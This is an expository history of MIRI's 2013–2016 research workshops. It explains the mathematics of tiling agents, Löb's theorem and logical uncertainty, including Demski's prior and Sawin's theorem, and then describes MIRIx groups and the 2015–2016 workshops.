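The paradox shows that the theories in an endless chain can't all be true if each fully trusts the next. The guarded chain's false belief therefore doesn't depend on the particular guard that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff chose. The result assumes that arithmetic can describe the sequence of theories, but this hardly restricts agents, because an agent has to be able to write down its successor's theory.

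Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh have since proved a sharper result about 2-consistent theories, which are theories that prove no false statement of the form "there is an x such that every y passes a certain mechanical test". Their theorem, which Łełyk and Walsh cite, is that no program can list an endless sequence of 2-consistent theories, each proving the next one 2-consistent. Sound theories are 2-consistent, and the reflection principle that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used implies 2-consistency, so the theorem rules out every sound chain of their kind. Łełyk and Walsh ask whether such a sequence can exist if no program can list it, and find that the answer depends on how one describes the sequence in arithmetic.

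Before the paradox, researchers had mostly worried that an agent would trust its successor too little. The paradox showed that an agent can also trust its successor so much that it passes every task on. Probabilistic reflection and the later reflective oracles, which also let systems trust others like themselves, have the same problem.

How serious this is depends on the goal. If somebody must press the button by noon, the last agent before noon has nobody to pass the task to, so it presses the button, and the earlier agents were right to rely on that. Fallenstein suggested requiring that events far enough in the future make only a small difference to how well the agent does. Some people doubted that an agent needs to get infinite problems right at all. These replies seem reasonable because every real task has a time limit, but they restrict the agent's goals in a way the original problem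 did not.

### Trusting only that the next theory is consistent

The other response was to weaken the trust. In *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, Fallenstein describes a chain worked out with Christiano. Each Tₙ is PA with a single extra axiom,

ψ(n) → "Tₙ₊₁ is consistent",

where ψ(n) is the same guard as before, but for ZFC, which is ZF with the axiom of choice. As before, PA can check each guard, so each theory proves that the next one is consistent.

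The proof that the chain is consistent starts by assuming, within ZFC, that ZFC is inconsistent. Then there is a smallest n that encodes a proof of a contradiction. The guard ψ(n) is false, so the extra axiom of Tₙ adds nothing and Tₙ is equivalent to PA. Then Tₙ₋₁ is PA with the axiom that PA is consistent, Tₙ₋₂ adds the consistency of that theory, and so on for finitely many steps up to T₀. ZFC proves that all these theories are consistent, so it proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent. Equivalently, it proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.

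Suppose T₀ were inconsistent. ZFC could verify the contradiction and would then prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem ZFC would be inconsistent. Hence if ZFC is consistent, so is T₀. The rest of the chain follows, because if Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ could prove both that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent and that it is consistent, which would make Tₙ inconsistent too. The extra axioms are therefore all true, and these theories, unlike the earlier ones, are sound.

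It is less clear what an agent can do with a successor whose theory is merely consistent, since a consistent theory can prove false statements, as PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" does. But a consistent Tₙ₊₁ never proves a false statement of the form "every number passes a certain mechanical test". If such a statement is false, some number fails the test, and Tₙ₊₁ can prove that this number fails. If Tₙ₊₁ also proved the statement, it would be inconsistent.

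Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world". If the world is computable, this goal means that at every time t, a finite calculation shows the world still intact. A parent using Tₙ can then build a child using Tₙ₊₁ and rely on the child's proofs. Pressing a button at some time is not a goal of this form, so the parent cannot rely on a child's proof that somebody will press it. The agents avoid the paradox only because they cannot rely on each other for such goals at all.

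Each theory in the chain is still weaker than the one before, because Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, which Tₙ₊₁ itself cannot prove. But the loss of strength is milder than in a finite chain. Logicians measure a theory's strength by its proof-theoretic ordinal, and no sequence of ordinals decreases forever, so from some point on all the theories have the same ordinal. Fallenstein conjectured that they all have the same ordinal as PA, but had no time to check this at the workshop.

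In a discussion of chains like these, a commenter asked why anyone would use T₁ when T₀ is stronger. Fallenstein answered that by the same argument nobody should use PA, since PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent is stronger.

The mathematics was already known. Łełyk and Walsh report that Haim Gaifman once asked whether a computable sequence could have this property, and they credit Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay with the answer. Such a sequence of sound theories extending PA exists, but PA cannot prove, for any such sequence, the general statement that every theory proves the next one consistent. Fallenstein's note also makes the second point in a footnote. The note's new contribution is the application to agents. Muehlhauser had wanted participants who knew more about related results, which would have saved some work here.

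Nik Weaver's reply to the tiling paper, *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, replaces provability with a notion of assertibility. He does not assume that every statement is either assertible or not, and any system of this kind that is sound about arithmetic can in effect verify its own soundness. The system can express the sentence "this sentence is not assertible", but it can't prove that it will never assert it, only that doing so would lead to asserting a contradiction.

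### Safe for an unknown number of steps

In parametric polymorphism, parent and child use exactly the same theory. Its language has an extra symbol κ that stands for some whole number, and the theory has no axiom that fixes its value. For every statement A there is an axiom:

if κ > 0, then □A → A′,

where A′ is A with κ − 1 in place of κ. If A is "this plan is safe for κ steps", a proof of A lets the agent conclude that the plan is safe for κ − 1 steps, provided κ is not 0.

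Löb's theorem doesn't turn this into a contradiction, because the theory cannot prove that κ is greater than 0. One can show that the theory is consistent by choosing a value for κ. If κ is 0, all the new axioms are true, since they apply only to positive κ. Now suppose that all the axioms are true when κ is n. If the theory proves A, then A is true when κ is n, which is what A′ means when κ is n + 1. So the new axioms are also true when κ is n + 1, and by induction they are true for every whole number.

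An agent can use this to tile. The child acts only when it proves that an action is safe for κ steps. The parent concludes that the child's action is safe for κ − 1 steps, which is enough because building the child accounts for the other step. From outside, we know that κ could be as large as we like, so we conclude that the line of agents is safe for any number of steps.

This theory does not include the claim that set theory is inconsistent, and an agent using it never has to hand over to a successor with a weaker theory. But it is hard to say what κ means to the agent. The *Walkthrough* calls it the "number of ineffable mystery" and treats the construction as a technical victory, not as a belief system for a real agent. A comment on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a post from May 2014, explains that even agents late in the line never discover that κ has run out.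 They learn nothing about κ and can always build a successor.

In another of the December notes, Fallenstein found a weakness of the method, which is that the agents' mathematical strength still decreases in one formalization. The May 2014 post was an attempt to extend the method by letting κ be an infinite ordinal, but its author later marked the construction as erroneous.

### Observations, probabilities and utility

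The constructions so far assume an agent that acts only on proofs and observes nothing. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also tried to relax both assumptions.

A child with sensors will learn facts that its parent did not know. The parent could check the child's behaviour for every possible combination of readings, but their number grows exponentially with the number of sensors. The paper instead has the parent reason that adding true observations to the child's beliefs will not spoil them. Formalizing this required all of ZF set theory, and the grandparent needed a theory stronger than ZF to trust the parent, so the descending chain returned at a higher level. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff thought parametric polymorphism could probably remove this chain, but had not written out a proof.

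Probabilities caused a different problem. The paper divides an agent into a suggester, which looks for actions and arguments, and a verifier, which approves them. In pure logic, only the verifier has to be trustworthy, because the worst the suggester can do is withhold a good proof, and then no action is approved. But suppose the agent accepts any bet worth at least $20 on average, and a coin flip pays $50 for heads and $10 for tails, for an average of $30. If the suggester has evidence that the coin landed tails and withholds it, the verifier approves a bet that will pay only $10. The paper's remedy is to require a child to observe every uncertain quantity before it acts, so the child can never act under uncertainty.

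It was also unclear what such an agent should aim for. It can't find the best possible action in a complicated world, but if it only has to reach a target, it may waste opportunities. For example, if the target is an expected value of 2 × 10¹⁵ and the agent finds an action worth 10¹⁶, it could meet the target exactly by taking that action with probability 30 per cent, doing nothing with probability 60 per cent, and destroying 10¹⁶ worth of value with probability 10 per cent.

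A third kind of agent, which the paper calls a meliorizer, starts with a fallback plan and switches whenever it can prove that another action is better. This design also has faults. If its fallback is to do nothing about an approaching asteroid, and the first improvement it finds is to save a thousand people and then shut down, it will do that and never look for a way to save everyone.

*Tiling Agents in Causal Graphs*, a technical report that Soares wrote for MIRI in 2014, examines whether meliorizers can tile. Its agent has a suggester and a verifier. The agent departs from its fallback plan only if the suggester finds an action and a proof, in the verifier's language, that the action has a higher expected utility. The report places this agent in a causal graph, a diagram of which events influence which others, where it can build a second agent. The first agent must still trust that the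 second one's verifier approves only true statements. Soares argues that a meliorizer can tile there under certain conditions. This was progress on goals that come in degrees, which the earlier constructions handled badly, but a meliorizer that tiles may still settle for saving a thousand people when it could save more.

### From workshop notes to a theorem prover

In the first report from the May 2014 workshop, Fallenstein and Stiennon turned from trust to the question of how an agent should act when it is unsure which preferences are right. A utility function can represent consistent preferences, and doubling all its values leaves those preferences unchanged. But if the agent averages over several candidate functions, a doubled one counts for twice as much. Fallenstein and Stiennon showed that the agent must in effect choose a number, which they called loudness, for each candidate. They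 did not say how to choose these numbers.

Work on trust continued outside the workshops. Fallenstein and Soares presented model polymorphism, a version of parametric polymorphism, at a conference on artificial general intelligence in 2014. Fallenstein then worked with Ramana Kumar of Cambridge, who had attended the November 2013 workshop in Oxford. In comments published by Open Philanthropy, MIRI describes Kumar as a major contributor to HOL, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, appeared at an interactive theorem proving conference in Nanjing in August 2015.

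The 2015 paper implements a reflection principle in HOL, so that a user can derive A from "HOL proves A". The method first uses an extra axiom to build, inside HOL, a model in which HOL's own axioms are true. Kumar had already shown how to build this model from a model of set theory, and, as MIRI's *New paper* explains, the 2015 paper shows that a simpler axiom supplies the model of set theory. Next, because HOL's rules preserve truth, anything HOL proves is true in the model. Finally, the program produces a proof that A means the same inside the model as outside it, so A holds.

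This does not contradict Löb's theorem, because the extra axiom makes the trusting system stronger than the one it trusts. A line of agents using it would therefore get weaker with each successor, like the line that starts from PA₁₀₀. To prevent this, the paper assumes an infinite hierarchy of such axioms and adds model polymorphism, so that an agent can reason about an unspecified level of the hierarchy.

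The paper thus put the ideas about trust in a form that a computer could check, but it did not contain an agent. Kumar and Fallenstein had a grant from the Future of Life Institute for the next goal, which was to build toy agents inside HOL. Kumar returned to Berkeley in April 2016 for a three-day workshop on self-reference in type theory and theorem provers.

### Tiling after the workshops

Abram Demski, who took part in the July 2013 workshop, was still working on tiling in November 2024, when he advertised for help in *Seeking Collaborators*. One commenter asked whether the Löbian obstacle was still worth working on. The commenter thought it mattered for an AI that improves itself all the way to superintelligence, but would have preferred research on systems whose learning algorithm stays fixed while what they learn becomes powerful, since proving such a system safe might be easier. The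 commenter was questioning the assumption in Yudkowsky's original argument that an AI would rewrite everything, not the mathematics.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a recent set of research notes, asks how much trust an agent needs if it does not know exactly what its successor will choose. The notes start from a 2025 theorem which assumes that the agent can count on its future self to pick the best action, and weaken this assumption to an approximation with an error of at most ε. They find that the error carries over to the final result without growing. The agent may still prefer some change to itself that breaks the pattern, but it expects to gain no more than ε from it. For the agent to tile in the long run, the error has to shrink towards zero as the agent learns, for all of its possible changes to itself at once.

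## July to December 2013: probabilities for unproved mathematical statements

The twin prime conjecture is the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes, such as 11 and 13, differ by 2. In 2013 nobody had proved or refuted it. Fallenstein used it to introduce one of the two main themes of the December workshop. Someone unsure about the conjecture should presumably become very slightly more confident each time someone finds a larger pair, but the usual rules of probability don't determine how much more.

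MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) distinguishes logical uncertainty from uncertainty about the physical world, such as what is behind a door. Logical uncertainty is about questions such as whether a given program ever stops, or whether the twin prime conjecture has a proof that would fit in a gigabyte. Logic already determines the answers, and a coherent reasoner that gives the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA) probability 1 also gives probability 1 to everything they imply. PA can prove that 11 and 13 are both prime, and can do the same for every other pair of twin primes, so such a reasoner is certain of each pair from the start and learns nothing by finding one.

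Some readers doubted that a probability for an unproved mathematical statement means anything. One answer was to bet on how many twin primes lie below some huge number, then settle the bet once there is enough computing power to count them. A commenter gave another answer, in which a person living in a simulation must choose how it will continue. In the first option, the simulation runs forever if a coin lands heads, which happens with probability p, and stops if it lands tails. In the second, the simulation searches for twin primes and runs for one more step whenever it finds a pair. Someone who is indifferent between the two gives probability p to the conjecture that there are infinitely many twin primes. The commenter quickly added that this is not quite right, since the second option might run for a very long time even if the conjecture is false.

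These probabilities would also matter to an agent whose environment contains powerful computers or other programs, because the results of its actions would depend on calculations it could not do itself.

### Demski's random theories

Demski had worked on the problem before MIRI's workshops began. Solomonoff's theory of induction predicts data by considering every program that could have produced them and giving shorter programs more weight. In a 2009 mailing-list message, *prior over assertions*, Demski looked for a counterpart for beliefs expressed as logical sentences instead of programs. He developed this into a full proposal for a prior, meaning the probabilities a reasoner starts with before updating on evidence, in *Logical Prior Probability*, which he presented at a conference in December 2012. Also in 2012, Hutter and others published a related paper, *Probabilities on Sentences in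 an Expressive Logic*, which built on Gaifman and Snir's work and studied what probabilities to give the remaining sentences when some already have theirs.

Demski's prior comes from a random process:

1. Start with some axioms, such as those of PA.
2. Draw a sentence at random, giving a sentence of length ℓ a weight of 2^−ℓ, so that each extra unit of length halves the weight.
3. Keep the sentence if it is consistent with the axioms and with everything kept so far. Otherwise discard it.
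4. Go back to step 2, and continue forever.

The process eventually settles every sentence, and the prior probability of a sentence is the chance that the resulting theory contains it. These probabilities are coherent because each run produces a single consistent theory.

As a small example, let Q be a property that the axioms don't mention, let U be "every number has Q", and suppose that the only sentences are U, Q(0) and their negations. Q(0) and its negation are shorter than U and its negation, so let them have twice the weight.

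| First sentence drawn | Chance | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1/6 | Q(0) must be true |
| not U | 1/6 | Q(0) is true half the time |
| Q(0) | 1/3 | U is true half the time |
| not Q(0) | 1/3 | U must be false |

U has probability 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3, and Q(0) has probability 1/6 + 1/12 + 1/3 = 7/12. Since U implies Q(0), learning the example Q(0) raises the probability of U from 1/3 to (1/3)/(7/12) = 4/7.

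No program can carry out step 3 exactly, because no program can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. But a program can accept each sentence provisionally, keep searching for contradictions, and revise its choices when it finds one. Its estimates converge to the right probabilities, although nobody can tell how close they are at any given time. Since no program can compute a coherent assignment that includes PA, this kind of approximation is the best available.

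### Believing every true generalisation

Participants in the July 2013 workshop spent about a day on Demski's paper and then discussed how to improve the prior. The prior's main defect was that confidence in a generalisation need not approach certainty, no matter how many examples support it.

Goldbach's conjecture, for instance, is the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose it is true but PA can't prove it. PA can still verify it for any particular even number above 2, so each case has probability 1. But the sentence "there is a counterexample" is consistent with PA, and the process has some fixed chance of drawing this sentence first and keeping it, so the conjecture's probability never reaches 1. In the theories that contain the sentence, the counterexample is a nonstandard number, larger than all the ordinary ones. Demski thought this result suited logic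 in general but not the whole numbers, where such counterexamples don't exist.

The obvious remedy is to require that a statement about all numbers have probability 1 whenever each of its cases does. Let R be a property that a program can always check in finite time.

- A **Π₁ statement** has the form "for all n, R(n)". Goldbach's conjecture is one. If it is false, a single counterexample refutes it.
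- A **Π₂ statement** has the form "for all n there is an m such that R(n, m)". The twin prime conjecture is one, because it is equivalent to "for all n there is an m greater than n such that m and m + 2 are both prime". No finite amount of checking can refute it.

Under the proposed requirement, a reasoner that believes PA would believe every true Π₁ statement. It would then believe every true statement of the form "there is an n such that for all m, R(n, m)", since each of these follows from a true Π₁ statement about a particular n. The same requirement would then apply to generalisations over those statements, and so on, until the reasoner believed every truth of arithmetic. No program can approximate such a reasoner, because arithmetic can define whatever a program's estimates converge to, and by Tarski's theorem it can't define its own truth. Demski reported that Hutter accepted this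 consequence, because Hutter's probabilities were meant to represent the inductive power of someone who could infallibly arrive at correct mathematical beliefs. Demski wanted probabilities that a program could approximate.

He therefore considered requiring certainty only about true Π₁ statements. This weaker requirement appealed to MIRI for two reasons. First, "this theory is consistent" is a Π₁ statement, since it means that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction. An AI would therefore come to believe in the consistency of any consistent axioms it started from, and could gradually strengthen them. Second, the AI would know something about its own estimates. The statement "from some time on, my estimate for S stays above c" has the form "there is an n such that for all m", so the AI would be certain of it whenever it was true. The same holds for upper bounds. This knowledge of its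 own estimates is very close to the reflection principle of November 2012.

### The theorem of July 2013

During the workshop Will Sawin of Princeton proved that the weaker requirement has a serious cost. MIRI lists this as the meeting's primary result.

**Theorem.** Suppose that a program's estimates P₁, P₂, P₃, … converge to a coherent assignment ℙ, and that ℙ gives probability 1 to PA's axioms and to every true Π₁ statement. Then ℙ gives probability 0 to some true Π₂ statement.

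The diagonal lemma leads to a short proof. Let G be a sentence equivalent to

"for every n above 0 there is an m greater than n such that P_m(⌜G⌝) < 1/n".

This is a Π₂ statement, because a program can calculate each estimate.

1. Suppose that G is false. Then for some n, every estimate for G after the nth is at least 1/n.
2. This fact about the estimates is a true Π₁ statement, so ℙ gives it probability 1. It implies that G is false, so ℙ(G) = 0.
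3. But estimates that stay at or above 1/n can't converge to 0. This is a contradiction, so G is true.
4. Since G is true, the estimates fall below 1/n for every n, at later and later times. They also converge, so ℙ(G) = 0.

Informally, G is a sentence equivalent to "my probability goes to zero". It is true, but the reasoner is certain that it is false. A reflective assignment from the November 2012 workshop likewise gives probability 0 to a true sentence, one equivalent to "my probability is 0". Demski found errors of this sort "quite tolerable", but worried that there could be many others. The point of using probabilities was to be reasonable about statements that one can't settle. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, no evidence with positive probability can raise a statement's probability from 0. The theorem doesn't imply that the twin prime conjecture would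 be one of these errors.

Sawin and Demski wrote a technical report that month, but MIRI did not release it until December 2014. The abstract, in MIRI's *New report* (2014), states the conclusion slightly more weakly, as "arbitrarily low" probabilities for some short true Π₂ statements. Readers wondered whether the theorem was a special case of a 1982 theorem by Gaifman and Snir. Alex Mennen looked into it and thought it probably was not. One reader explained that Gaifman and Snir's probabilities assign probability 1 to every arithmetical truth, so no program can approximate them, whereas Sawin's theorem is about probabilities that a program can approximate.

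One response is to relax coherence. The usual argument for coherence is that an incoherent bettor can be made to lose money for certain. This assumes that every bet is eventually settled, but a bet on a statement that nobody ever proves or refutes might never be settled. That gives a reason to let the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to less than 1.

At the workshop, Herreshoff proposed an extreme version that draws only Π₁ statements. If such a statement is false, PA can verify a counterexample, so the process never keeps the statement. If it is true, the process eventually draws and keeps it. The resulting theory therefore contains every true Π₁ statement, as desired, but may leave more complicated statements open. G would still have probability 0 of being in the theory, but so would its negation, so the theory would leave G undecided rather than get it wrong. Demski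 thought the method was perhaps too limiting but the general idea was promising.

### December 2013: nine cases out of ten

John Baez took part in the December workshop, and Fallenstein recommended reading his blog post about it before the technical notes. According to *Logic, Probability, Reflection, and more*, Baez described the two main themes as scientific induction in mathematics and Löb's theorem. Baez also wrote about Löb's theorem on Google+ during the week. Timothy Gowers, who had commented on MIRI's first draft nine months earlier, asked there for the merest hint of what the theorem had to do with AI. Qiaochu Yuan, who had attended the April and July workshops, answered with the problem of an AI that must approve its descendants.

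The work on induction is described by Hahn (2013), in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, a note that credits Christiano and others as well. It imagines a mathematician with a finite memory, who can consider only a limited set S of sentences. The mathematician has to give two equivalent sentences the same probability only if a proof of their equivalence can be written entirely with sentences in S. This relaxes the assumption of logical omniscience, since a theorem whose proof needs sentences outside S can remain uncertain. The group settled on four properties that a good prior should have:

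- A program can compute it, and can quickly approximate the effect of learning a new axiom.
- As S grows to include every sentence, the probabilities approach a coherent limit that doesn't depend on the order in which sentences were added.
- Any sentence of length ℓ that coherence doesn't rule out has a probability of at least 2^−ℓ.
- After learning that 90 per cent of a long list of statements are true, the mathematician gives each one a probability of about 0.9, unless coherence demands otherwise.

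By the July theorem, a prior with the first three properties could not become certain of every true Π₁ statement, because it would be approximable in the limit and would never give a true sentence probability 0. The fourth property was the hardest to make precise, and the group spent most of its discussion on it.

Christiano had noticed that Demski's prior seemed to lack the fourth property. Suppose the axioms don't constrain a property Q, and we learn that exactly 90 per cent of the numbers from 1 to 10¹⁰⁰ have it. Q(n) and "not Q(n)" have the same length, so the process is equally likely to draw either, and it decides the first cases it reaches by fair coin flips. After about 2 × 10⁹⁹ cases, roughly half have come out false, which is all the exceptions allowed. The remaining 8 × 10⁹⁹ cases must then be true.

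A list of ten statements, exactly nine of them true, shows the effect. The first statement drawn is true with probability 1/2. The second is false only if the first was true and the next coin flip also comes out false, so it is true with probability 3/4. The third is true with probability 7/8, and so on. The ten probabilities average 0.9, but the early statements get much less.

This does harm because Demski's process favours short sentences, whereas in a random order each statement would be equally likely to come early. Most numbers below 10¹⁰⁰ can be specified only by writing out about a hundred digits, but a few have much shorter descriptions. Hahn's example is the number obtained by multiplying a tower of sevens by π, rounding down and keeping the last hundred digits. Its digits look random and it has no known connection with Q, yet the prior gives Q a probability of about 0.5 for this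 number instead of 0.9. In effect, the prior makes exceptions more likely among numbers that are easy to describe.

### Did the note condition correctly?

The reader who found the note's calculation inconsistent argued from symmetry. In the example with ten statements, the original process makes all 1,024 combinations of true and false equally likely. Conditioning on "exactly nine are true" means discarding the combinations that don't fit and keeping the relative weights of the others. Ten equally likely combinations remain, and each statement is true in nine of them, so each statement has probability 0.9, as it should. The note's calculation instead imposed the condition at the start and then reran the process with fair coins, which does not follow Bayes' rule.

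The objection is correct but limited. Hahn replied with an example in which the statistical claim is one of the sentences the process can draw. Let q be "exactly one of a, b and c is true", and suppose the process settles a first, then q, then b and c. There is a 1/4 chance that a and q are both true, and a 1/4 chance that a is false and q is true, in which case b and c are equally likely to be the true one. Conditioning properly on q therefore assigns probability 1/2 to a and 1/4 each to b and c, whereas a fair treatment would assign 1/3 to each of the three.

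With this reply, the main point still seems to hold, because Demski's process draws statistical sentences along with all the others. Fair coin flips would almost never make exactly 90 per cent of 10¹⁰⁰ cases true, so in nearly all the runs where the claim holds, the process drew and kept either that claim or another general sentence that implies it. If it drew only the claim itself, it then decided the short cases by fair coin flips, as the note described.

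Demski was not convinced that his prior had a problem. He pointed out that many other general sentences would also make 90 per cent of the cases true. One example is "Q holds for every number not divisible by 10", which is short and becomes much more probable once the statistic is known. In his view, the note covered only a narrow subset of the theories that the process produces.

The next question was what would happen if no such rule existed. Suppose that an agent observes a long sequence of outcomes that are true 90 per cent of the time and otherwise patternless. It should expect about 90 per cent of the next 10¹⁰⁰ outcomes to be true, but would it give each of them a probability of 0.9, or would it give those with short descriptions something closer to 0.5? One person replied that the prior also contains partial theories, such as "Q(x) holds if F(x) or G(x) does", that leave F and G unspecified.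 If F and G are like independent fair coins, Q has probability 0.75, and more elaborate combinations come closer to 0.9. The same person argued that Demski's prior is close enough to Solomonoff's that it can't do too badly where Solomonoff's does well, but conceded that the probabilities in the simplest cases might still be pulled towards 0.5.

Later work gave some reason to doubt this comparison with Solomonoff. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a version of the prior, which Fallenstein and Demski helped develop, that draws random programs instead of random sentences. *A problem with the modified Demski prior* argues that even this version lacks the good properties of Solomonoff's method on ordinary empirical problems, although the argument is a sketch with an acknowledged gap.

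### Repairs that were not finished

Another reader suggested drawing the sentences in S with equal probability, whatever their length. That would remove the bias towards short cases, but also the preference for simple theories, without which the prior could not learn from patterns. Choosing a random combination of truth values for all the sentences in S would make the probabilities depend heavily on which sentences are in S, and they would not approach a limit as S grows.

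A workshop participant distinguished between forming a general claim from observations and applying that claim to a particular number. Existing proposals, including Demski's, could already generalise, for example by learning from observations that a property holds for 90 per cent of numbers. The group had difficulty applying the general claim to one number. This is especially hard if the number also belongs to another sequence with different statistics, because it is then unclear which percentage to use.

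Hahn lists three ideas for repairing the prior, none developed enough to count as a proposal. Christiano suggested choosing the coherent probabilities that maximise a quantity like entropy (a measure of how evenly probability is spread) that gives more weight to short sentences. The main aim was to make the prior easier to compute.

The group thought the most promising idea was to change what the mathematician learns. The evidence would be "a case drawn at random, with short cases favoured, is true with probability 90 per cent" instead of "90 per cent of the cases are true". The percentage would then apply directly to the cases that the process reaches first. But the mathematician can't state this evidence, because the weights used for drawing sentences are not part of the language. The group thought it could probably add symbols for the weights, much as the first workshop had added a symbol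 for probability, but it had not worked out how.

The last idea relied on compression. A list in which 90 per cent of the statements are true is more predictable than a list of coin flips, so a shorter list of other statements can convey the same information. If the process drew groups of statements at once, it might favour these compressed descriptions and so get the percentages right without a special rule.

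None of this determined how much a new pair of twin primes should add to one's confidence. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a later prior by Sam Eisenstat that reuses Demski's method of drawing sentences, with a simpler test of consistency. This prior updates by Bayes' rule and converges to coherent probabilities, and nobody can push the probability it assigns to a statement up and down forever by choosing which proofs to give it.

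## 2014 to 2016: local groups, introductory weekends and machine learning workshops

MIRI held only one research workshop in 2014, the May meeting of nine people who had all attended before. It wanted to give its staff time to write up existing results and to put more effort into recruiting. MIRI had started the year with several open problems and "very few people available to do the work". The May meeting led to technical reports, including the one on loudness and one by Yudkowsky on tiling among agents that maximise expected utility in stages. Since the meeting included no newcomers, MIRI looked for new people in other ways.

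### Local groups and a research forum

In 2014 MIRI began to reimburse mathematicians, computer scientists and formal philosophers for the cost of running their own workshops, called MIRIx workshops. MIRI said it wanted more people to think about AI safety, and wanted to find researchers to invite to its main workshops and to hire. A MIRIx workshop could be several days of research on one problem, or a few friends reading MIRI's papers together over snacks. MIRI sometimes sent a researcher to a group's first meeting to give tutorials, or had one join by video call. By March 2015 there were 14 active groups, and about 85 people had attended at least one meeting.

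The meetings varied a lot. *Meetup : MIRIx Tel-Aviv* (2014) announced a July workshop on how to assign probabilities to logical sentences for use in updateless decision theory. *MIRIxAtlanta* (2014) invited anyone interested in maths, programming or AI to a meeting the next day. The Future of Humanity Institute hosted a MIRIx workshop on what the technical agenda for AI safety should contain, and the participants included Christiano, Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord.

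Sam Eisenstat's *MIRIxUW workshop report* (2015) describes an ordinary meeting in Waterloo, Ontario, on 7 February 2015, where four people discussed three texts on logical uncertainty, including Demski's paper on logical priors. They spent most of the time on a 2014 paper by Christiano. They went through its definition of Bregman divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of numbers are, and worked out why it made sense to optimise this quantity when updating beliefs. One participant noticed a connection between another of the paper's definitions and quantum logic. Eisenstat concluded that the group most needed to learn first-order logic, and offered to lecture on it.

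This was more like a reading group than a research workshop, but it fitted MIRI's plan. Eisenstat attended a MIRI workshop in Berkeley three months later, and both numbered workshops in 2016. Scott Garrabrant, who later devised logical induction, also came to MIRI through MIRIx. These cases don't show how often the plan worked. MIRI discontinued the programme in 2024, when the programme's page listed 15 groups, including ones in Kagoshima and Zagreb.

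People in different cities also needed somewhere to share unfinished work, so MIRI opened the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum to the public on 18 March 2015. It had been in private use for several months (*Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum*, 2015). Many of its first users came from a closed email group on decision theory or from Less Wrong, the group blog where much of the earlier discussion had taken place. Academics whom MIRI had sent to Less Wrong had wondered why the same site discussed cryonics and Harry Potter. The new forum was much narrower. LaVictoire's *Welcome, new contributors!* ruled out posts on general mathematical logic, general advances in AI and existential risk unless they applied these topics directly to MIRI's problems. The AI Alignment Forum replaced the forum in 2018.

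### The summer of 2015

Interest in AI safety grew quickly after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014 and the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. *An Astounding Year* (MIRI, 2015) explains that MIRI expected this and prepared to grow. MIRI had only three researchers, and finding more people who could do its kind of research had become the bottleneck. It therefore organised six introductory workshops between May and August 2015 and invited promising applicants and MIRIx participants. About 25 people had accepted before MIRI had sent all the invitations.

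Each workshop lasted three days, and all but the first ran from Friday to Sunday. Three were on decision theory, two on logical uncertainty and one on Vingean reflection, MIRI's name for the problem of trusting a successor more capable than oneself. Nine people attended the first workshop and eleven attended each of the others. Fallenstein, LaVictoire, Soares and Yudkowsky from MIRI attended all of them. The other places went to 40 different people, and 35 of them had never attended a numbered workshop. That is as many people as had attended all the 2013 workshops combined.

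At each workshop, participants discussed the open problems in one topic and began projects, some of which they wrote up on the new forum. The second decision theory workshop led to a post called *Fixed point theorem in the finite and infinite case*, and the third to *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if a program had given a different output from the one its code determines. An agent that knows its own code needs such claims to compare the actions it could take, but ordinary logic is little help, because everything follows from a false statement about the output. The second logical uncertainty workshop led to *What's logical coherence for anyway?* MIRI describes all three as projects begun at the workshops. It lists no main theorem for any of the six workshops, though it does for those of November 2012 and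 July 2013.

In July MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality also ran a summer fellows programme to help computer scientists and mathematicians contribute to AI alignment research. MIRI gained one full-time and two part-time researchers from the programme, according to its *2016 summer program recap*. The programme ran again for 16 days in 2016, with 14 participants, from undergraduates to assistant professors.

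MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) reports that MIRI had thought it could expand faster than planned because of the growing interest. Its research team doubled from three to six during 2015, even though Soares moved to a role outside research. The four new researchers, LaVictoire, Taylor, Critch and Garrabrant, had all attended a workshop. The first three had attended the one in April 2013, so a workshop could lead to a hire two years later.

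### The meetings of 2016

MIRI held or co-hosted ten workshops in Berkeley in 2016, on a wider range of subjects than before.

| Dates | Workshop | Participants | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 April | Self-reference, type theory and formal verification | 8 | Systems that model themselves |
| 28–29 May | Colloquium: transparency | 20 | Making AI systems easier to understand without making them less capable |
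| 4–5 June | Colloquium: robustness | 14 | Making sure that failures do little harm and that people notice them |
| 11–12 June | Colloquium: preference specification | 20 | Getting a system to do what its designers mean |
| 17 June | Colloquium: agent models | 20 | Agents whose actions affect themselves and other agents |
| 12–14 August | Eighth numbered workshop | 9 | Decision theory; logical counterfactuals |
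| 26–28 August | First on machine learning | 11 | Side effects; testing explanations; Goodhart's law |
| 21–23 October | Second on machine learning | 8 | Learning concepts; censored representations |
| 11–13 November | Ninth numbered workshop | 13 | Safe exploration; self-modifying decision theories |
| 1–3 December | Third on machine learning | 10 | Cautious ways of learning concepts; limits on optimisation |

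The April workshop continued the work on theorem provers. Many programs that check proofs use a type theory, a formal language in which every expression has a type, such as "whole number" or "proof of A". MIRI had wanted to hire one or two type theorists since 2015 to build tools for this research, but in early 2017 it postponed the plan for at least six months.

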